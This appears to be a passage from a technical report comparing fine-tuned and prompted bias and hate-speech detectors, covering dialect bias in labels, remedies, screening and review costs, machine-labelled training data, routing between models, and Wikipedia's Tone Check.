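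Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

Annotators' beliefs can lead to misses as well as false alarms. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. They were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, as Sabadin and colleagues report. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore wrongly remove Black writers' posts and leave up posts that attack them.

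A dataset can be lopsided even if its labels are correct. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites a hate speech dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it could learn to recognise those authors' style.

The dialect problem has persisted despite these warnings. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used fine-tuned classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. Average scores don't show how many harmless posts a platform would remove, since that depends on the threshold the platform sets.

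Prompted models may have a similar fault. Developers often train chat models using reward models, which score answers according to human preferences. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching those preferences for texts in African American English. This is only indirect evidence about detectors, because a reward model influences how a chat model answers but doesn't look for bias itself.

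### Remedies for uneven errors

The weighted loss is the easiest remedy to try for a fine-tuned detector. It reduced RoBERTa-base's largest gap in missed bias from 0.49 to 0.19 but raised the overall false positive rate. Weighting also can't help with a group that is missing from the training data. *HateBench* (2025) gives refugees as an example of a group that some datasets leave out. A team that wants to protect refugees would then need new labelled texts.

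Weighting can't correct prejudiced labels either, and could even strengthen their influence. A team can have annotators who know the dialect relabel the posts, then retrain the model. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposes adversarial training for cases where the labels remain faulty. A second classifier is trained to identify the dialect from the model's internal representation of a text, while the model is trained to prevent that identification.

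A prompted detector's rules are easy to change, but the model may not apply them evenly. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess miss rate for hate speech against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and both changes could be due to chance.

The same definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants, raising its excess miss rate for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's explanations cited this omission as the reason for passing sentences it had previously flagged. A team that lists protected groups in its prompt should therefore check that the list is complete.

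Asking a model to be fair can reduce its own bias without making it better at detecting bias. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to avoid bias and stereotypes, its political gap shrank from 6 points to 1. But the share of slanted articles it recognised as slanted also fell, from 15% to 7%, which left little room for a difference between left and right.

After fine-tuning on 300 articles, with equal numbers from the left, right and center, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 82% of the center articles in the test set, mostly as left-leaning. Its F1 rose from 26 to 78, but a detector that flagged every article would have scored 80, because two thirds of the test articles were slanted.

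Retrieved examples worked better in Majumdar and colleagues' tests, where ten of them cut Llama-3.1-8B's largest gap between groups in missed bias from 0.61 to 0.30. But they widened Llama Guard's gap from 0.51 to 0.76, even though that model missed less bias overall. A balanced set of examples, with biased and harmless texts about every group, might avoid this.

Sabadin and colleagues point out that raising the threshold for flagging texts in one dialect reduces false alarms for its speakers but also leaves them less protected from abuse.

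A team needs enough test texts about each group to tell whether its chosen remedy worked. With 100 biased posts per group and miss rates near 10%, the difference between two groups' miss rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap as large as Hy4's would be barely detectable. Using the same sentences for every group, as Wang and Song did, makes the comparison more precise because it removes the noise caused by differences between the texts.

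## Cost, upkeep and systems that use both

Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start, when people label the training texts. A prompted detector costs little to set up but more to run on each text than a fine-tuned one.

### Labels, training and changes to the definition

In a cost estimate for moderation, Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator earns $20 an hour and reads 100 tweets in that time, so each judgement costs 20 cents. At that rate, 2,000 texts with three readers each cost $1,200. Labelling costs more when bias is rare. At 4% prevalence, finding 1,000 biased posts would take 25,000 labels and cost $5,000 with one reader per post. News articles cost more to label because they take longer to read.

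A zero-shot prompt avoids the cost of labeling training data, but a prompt with retrieved examples may not, because someone has to label the collection the examples come from.

Training a small encoder takes very little compute by comparison. RoBERTa-base trains on BABE in about four minutes, so a hundred trial runs would take less than seven hours on one GPU.

Changing the definition of bias usually costs less with a prompted detector, because the team doesn't have to relabel training texts or retrain. OpenAI writes that its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, lets it update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. With either method, the team has to relabel its test set, since the old labels follow the old definition.

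Both kinds of detector need regular checks after launch. A team can check precision by labeling 400 flagged texts for $80, but checking recall costs much more when bias is rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as in Tonneau and colleagues' sample, a team has to read about 34,500 random posts to find 100 hateful ones, which would cost $6,900.

### Screening ten million texts

Majumdar and colleagues report the median time each detector took per text. The table scales those times up to ten million texts, assuming that a GPU rents for $2 an hour and that the detector processes one text at a time. The 70-billion-parameter model needs two GPUs because its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

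| Detector | Milliseconds per text | Hours for ten million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 13 | 36 | $72 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 36 | 100 | $200 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 102 | 283 | $570 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten examples | 378 | 1,050 | $2,100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 591 | 1,642 | $6,600 |
| One human reader | 36,000 | 100,000 | $2,000,000 |

The large Llama model would take 68 days and RoBERTa-base a day and a half. Processing many texts at once would shorten all the machine times, and different hardware would change the ratios. But even the slowest detector costs far less than a human reader.

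Companies that host large models usually charge by the token instead. If the definition, examples and text total 1,000 tokens per prompt, classifying ten million texts takes ten billion tokens, and every 10 cents in the price per million tokens adds $1,000 to the bill. Ten examples added only 8% to the 70-billion-parameter model's running time, but they could double the length of a short prompt. Retrieval can keep prompts short by sending only the most relevant examples. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of financial texts in which retrieving 2.2% of the examples matched or beat GPT-4's ordinary few-shot accuracy.

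The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the cost of reaching a given level of capability with large models falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two sets of maths problems. None of these estimates concerns bias detection.

Suppose a team can either spend $5,000 on labels for RoBERTa-base or run Llama-3.1-70B without examples, which takes 545 milliseconds per text. On the assumptions above, each text costs about $0.0006 more with Llama, so the labels pay for themselves after roughly 8 million texts. If Llama's price fell tenfold and RoBERTa's stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to about 94 million texts. A small project would then have little financial reason to train a classifier, although the classifier's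 accuracy might still justify it.

### False alarms when bias is rare

Computing is often the smaller expense, because people may have to read whatever the detector flags. If a share π of texts is biased, and the detector has recall r and false positive rate f, its precision is

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The table uses Majumdar and colleagues' error rates for ten million texts of which 5% are biased.

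| | Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Biased texts caught, of 500,000 | 477,000 | 476,500 |
| Unbiased texts flagged | 5.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Precision | 8% | 18% |
| Cost of one person reading every flagged text | $1,150,000 | $520,000 |

The two detectors catch almost the same number of biased texts, but reviewing the prompted model's flags costs about $630,000 more. That is about a hundred times the difference in computing cost, so a cheaper prompted model won't remove fine-tuning's cost advantage here unless it also raises fewer false alarms.

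These figures probably make both detectors look worse than they would be in practice. Many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention a group or a stereotype, which makes them easy to mistake for biased ones, whereas most ordinary posts are about something else. A team could also raise DeBERTa's threshold, though it would then miss more bias. DeBERTa's false positive rate would have to fall from 22.5% to 5% for half of its flags to be correct while it still caught 95% of biased texts. If only 0.29% of texts were biased, the rate would have to be below 0.3%.

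### Sorting posts for human moderators

Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave the existing classifiers both high precision and high recall on a representative sample of tweets. Zero-shot GPT-5.1 had the same weakness.

They scored the classifiers by average precision, which averages the precision measured at each hateful tweet in the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.003, the share of tweets that are hateful. The best classifier for each language scored from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French, and 0.11 in English. Many false alarms were insults that didn't target a protected group. Such insults made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it.

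A classifier this imprecise shouldn't delete posts by itself, but it can decide which ones people read first. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system:

1. The best classifier for the language gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program multiplies the score by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies and shares in the tweet's first ten minutes.
3. Moderators read the tweets from the top of the list until they run out of time, with three people judging each tweet.

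If three moderators read each tweet, a thousand moderators working eight hours at 100 tweets an hour would review about 267,000 tweets a day. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, the system would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would cost 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. For comparison, the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of a company's turnover. Having only one moderator read each tweet would cut the cost by two thirds but allow more mistakes.

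The plan is affordable because few hateful tweets attract attention. Two thirds received no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, including those hardly anyone saw, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

The simulation is optimistic in two ways. It uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure how much engagement moderators prevent, but a real moderator could only prevent later engagement. It also assumes that moderators correctly remove every hateful tweet they read. On the other hand, Tonneau and colleagues deliberately assumed that reviewing is slow and expensive.

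They conclude that hate persists online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their results support this best for languages such as German, where about 1,000 moderators would prevent much of the exposure to hate. Arabic would need at least ten times as many, partly because the classifiers rank Arabic tweets less well.

GPT-5.1, as tested, couldn't rank posts for such a queue. Newer prompted models might be able to, since the typed decision models that Šuppa and Kopčan tested return a probability for each answer.

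### Training a small model on a large model's labels

A team can also use a large model once, to label training data, and then run a small classifier. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled texts from the source that the detector will screen.
2. Have several large models label each text, using the same definition, and keep the majority's verdict.
3. Fine-tune a small classifier on these labels.
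4. Test the classifier on texts that people have labelled.

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) tried this on media bias in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. Three models produced 48,330 labels, about 13 times as many as in BABE. Having three people label each text would have cost about $29,000 at 20 cents a judgement. Running Llama-3.1-70B three times over the same texts would cost about $95 under the earlier assumptions.

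According to Kath and colleagues, the resulting classifier beat each of its three teachers by 5–9% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. On BABE and BASIL, it performed close to or better than classifiers trained on human labels.

A student model can be more accurate than its teachers because some of the teachers' errors are random. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Training the student on thousands of labels averages out some of the remaining noise. Neither voting nor training removes errors that all the models share. In Wessel and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other much more closely than with people, so three votes from large models may provide little more information than one.

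Horych and colleagues also ran behavioural stress tests, which exposed limitations and trade-offs in the classifier despite its good benchmark scores. A team that trains on machine labels should therefore also test its classifier on contrast examples, such as a biased sentence paired with a report that quotes it.

Systematic errors in the labels can be large. Kotte found that one small Mistral model wrongly labelled 60% of harmless texts as hate speech, and that none of four changes to the prompt worked for every model tested. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models trained only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few texts as abusive, while models further trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. Each type of model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so a classifier trained on its labels would probably err the same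 way.

Low prevalence makes this worse. If Llama-3.1-70B labelled a random sample in which 5% of the texts were biased, and made errors at its benchmark rates, 92% of the texts it labelled biased would be harmless. A classifier trained on those labels would mostly learn to flag the kinds of harmless text that Llama mislabels. Slanted wording is more common in news, so Horych and colleagues' method should work better there than on posts where bias is rare.

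Labelling with a large model is fast even for long texts. *Decoding News Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini labelled 9,790 news articles for several kinds of bias in about six hours, or one every 2.2 seconds. The prompt contained definitions and a sample of the output format. Cost was one reason for keeping it simple, since every extra token would have been sent with each article.

### Passing selected texts to a larger model

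A team can keep the large model but run it only on texts that a small classifier selects. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to find relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then checks against a detailed policy. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users don't have to wait for the result. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar system for social bias.

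Majumdar and colleagues' error rates allow a rough estimate of how such a system could perform at detecting bias. Suppose DeBERTa-v2-XL classifies every text, Llama-3.1-70B checks those it flags, and the system flags a text only if both models do. If 5% of the texts were biased, Llama would process 26% of them all, and the average time per text would be about 257 milliseconds instead of 591.

If the two models' errors were independent, the false positive rate would fall to 0.225 × 0.557, or 12.5%, and precision would rise from DeBERTa's 18% to 28%. Recall would fall from 95% to 91%, because both models would have to flag a text. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, since both models are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless posts about minorities.

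Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, built a more elaborate system for implicit hate, called FAID, which chooses a method according to what a comment leaves out:

1. A BERT model sorts comments into three categories, after training on five labelled comments from each.
2. If the meaning is plain from the wording, as in "He only got the job because he is black", a BERT model also gives the verdict.
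3. If the comment alludes to a particular group or event, a large model explains the allusion, and BERT judges the comment together with the explanation.
4. If the comment depends on missing background, a large model infers the background and gives the verdict, following written guidance that it has refined on ten labelled comments.

The table shows results on SBIC, with GPT-4 as the large model. DuPL is an earlier system in which a large model generates arguments about which elements of a comment may be hateful.

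| System | Accuracy | Calls to a large model per comment | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a trained prompt | 66.6% | 0 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 75.4% | – | – |
| DuPL | 79.6% | 2.47 | 6.40 |
| FAID | 82.3% | 0.7 | 1.84 |

FAID is clearly faster than DuPL, although the times include network delays. Its gain in accuracy is less certain because DuPL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points over three runs. On another English dataset, FAID had higher accuracy than DuPL but a lower F1 (71.5 versus 74.0).

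Routing made FAID faster but may not have made it more accurate. On SBIC comments with a plain meaning, the method for missing background was right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for BERT. If about 30% of comments are plain, as 0.7 calls per comment suggests, using that method for every comment would give an accuracy of about 83.5%, slightly above FAID's. But it would take far longer, since BERT needs only 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for a plain comment.

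The BERT model chose the right category for 81% of SBIC comments. Replacing its choices with categories assigned by people raised FAID's final accuracy by only 0.6 points, so most of FAID's remaining errors come from the methods. A weaker sorting model cut accuracy to 52%. That drop is hard to explain by bad sorting alone, because every method scored at least 66% on comments meant for a different method.

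Wang and colleagues' results apply mainly to teams with few labels. The fully fine-tuned encoders they compared with FAID were trained on 800 labelled SBIC comments, far fewer than the dataset contains. The method for allusions also trains on the unlabelled test comments, using its own predictions as labels. To reproduce this, a platform would have to collect a batch of new comments and retrain on them, which adds to running costs.

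### Why Wikipedia's Tone Check uses a small model

Wikipedia's Tone Check prompts people to revise promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording before they publish an edit. It uses a BERT model and is Wikipedia's first edit check to rely on machine learning, according to the project page, *Edit check/Tone Check*.

The Wikimedia Foundation wanted the prompt to appear less than half a second after someone finishes a sentence or paragraph, and only if the model's confidence is at least 90%. These requirements suit a small classifier. Majumdar and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama took 545 milliseconds without examples, which is over the limit. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama took 307 milliseconds and RoBERTa-base took 13, so the Llama leaves less time for network delays. A classifier also gives a score that the software can compare with the 90% threshold, whereas the confidence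 ratings from prompted models were unreliable in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The Wikimedia Foundation's own comparison also favoured BERT, which had higher precision and recall than the best prompted model on promotional language. The comparison used older models, and a current one might be more accurate, but it would still have to return a result in time for every paragraph that people add. The foundation serves BERT through its own systems and has kept GPUs as an option for later.

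The high threshold makes sense because the foundation's later detectors were often wrong, and editors may start to ignore a tool that often flags neutral sentences. But a model's predictions at 90% confidence aren't necessarily right 90% of the time, so the team has to check the threshold against labelled edits.

Tone Check also shows that a small model can take a lot of work to maintain. For the first version, the Wikimedia Foundation looked for languages in which the model would be precise enough, newcomers often added promotional text, and training data was easy to get. The foundation explains that each wiki needs its own evaluation because its rules on biased language may differ, even if the model can handle the language. It also lists a silent setting that tags edits without showing the writer anything, so a team can count false alarms before they bother anyone. By July 2026, Tone Check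 was on by default at partner wikis, but the foundation had not finished rolling it out to all wikis.

The Media Bias Detector's team had a different task and chose prompting. Fine-tuning would require labels for every kind of answer their system gives, from an article's topic to its political lean, and the system doesn't need to respond within half a second. At the speed reported in *Decoding News Bias*, processing 500 articles would take about 18 minutes.

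People monitor the Media Bias Detector's labels over time by checking the model's answers instead of labelling articles independently. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) explains that this is because readers seldom agree closely on a whole article's tone or lean. Checking is faster, but it may overstate accuracy because people who see a plausible answer first are more likely to accept it.

### Conditions that favour each choice

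Prompting suits a team better when it has few labeled examples, expects to change its definition of bias, or needs many kinds of answers about a modest number of texts. OpenAI recommends its policy-reading models in similar conditions, such as when harms are new or changing, or when explanations matter more than speed.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when the definition of bias is stable and the detector will process millions of similar texts, or when it has to respond while someone is typing. It is also safer where bias is rare and people must review every flag, as long as tests on the team's own posts confirm its lower false positive rate.

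Machine-made labels suit a team with many texts and no budget for thousands of human labels. The team should first compare the large model's labels with a few hundred of its own, looking separately at missed bias, false alarms and the share of texts labelled biased. If the large model labels 30% of posts as biased and people label only 5% of the same posts that way, its labels aren't ready to use for training.

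Routing is worthwhile when a fast classifier can rule out most texts without missing much bias. If the classifier sends a share q of texts to the large model, the average time per text is t₁ + qt₂, where t₁ is the classifier's time per text and t₂ is the large model's. With DeBERTa-v2-XL and Llama-3.1-70B, routing saves no time once q exceeds about 83%. A classifier that misses 20% of biased texts limits the system's recall to 80%, however good the large model is.

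A team that starts with a prompt can save the verdicts its reviewers correct and later switch to a classifier trained on them. It should also have people label a random sample of the texts the prompt marked as unbiased. Otherwise the training data will contain no examples of the bias the prompt missed.
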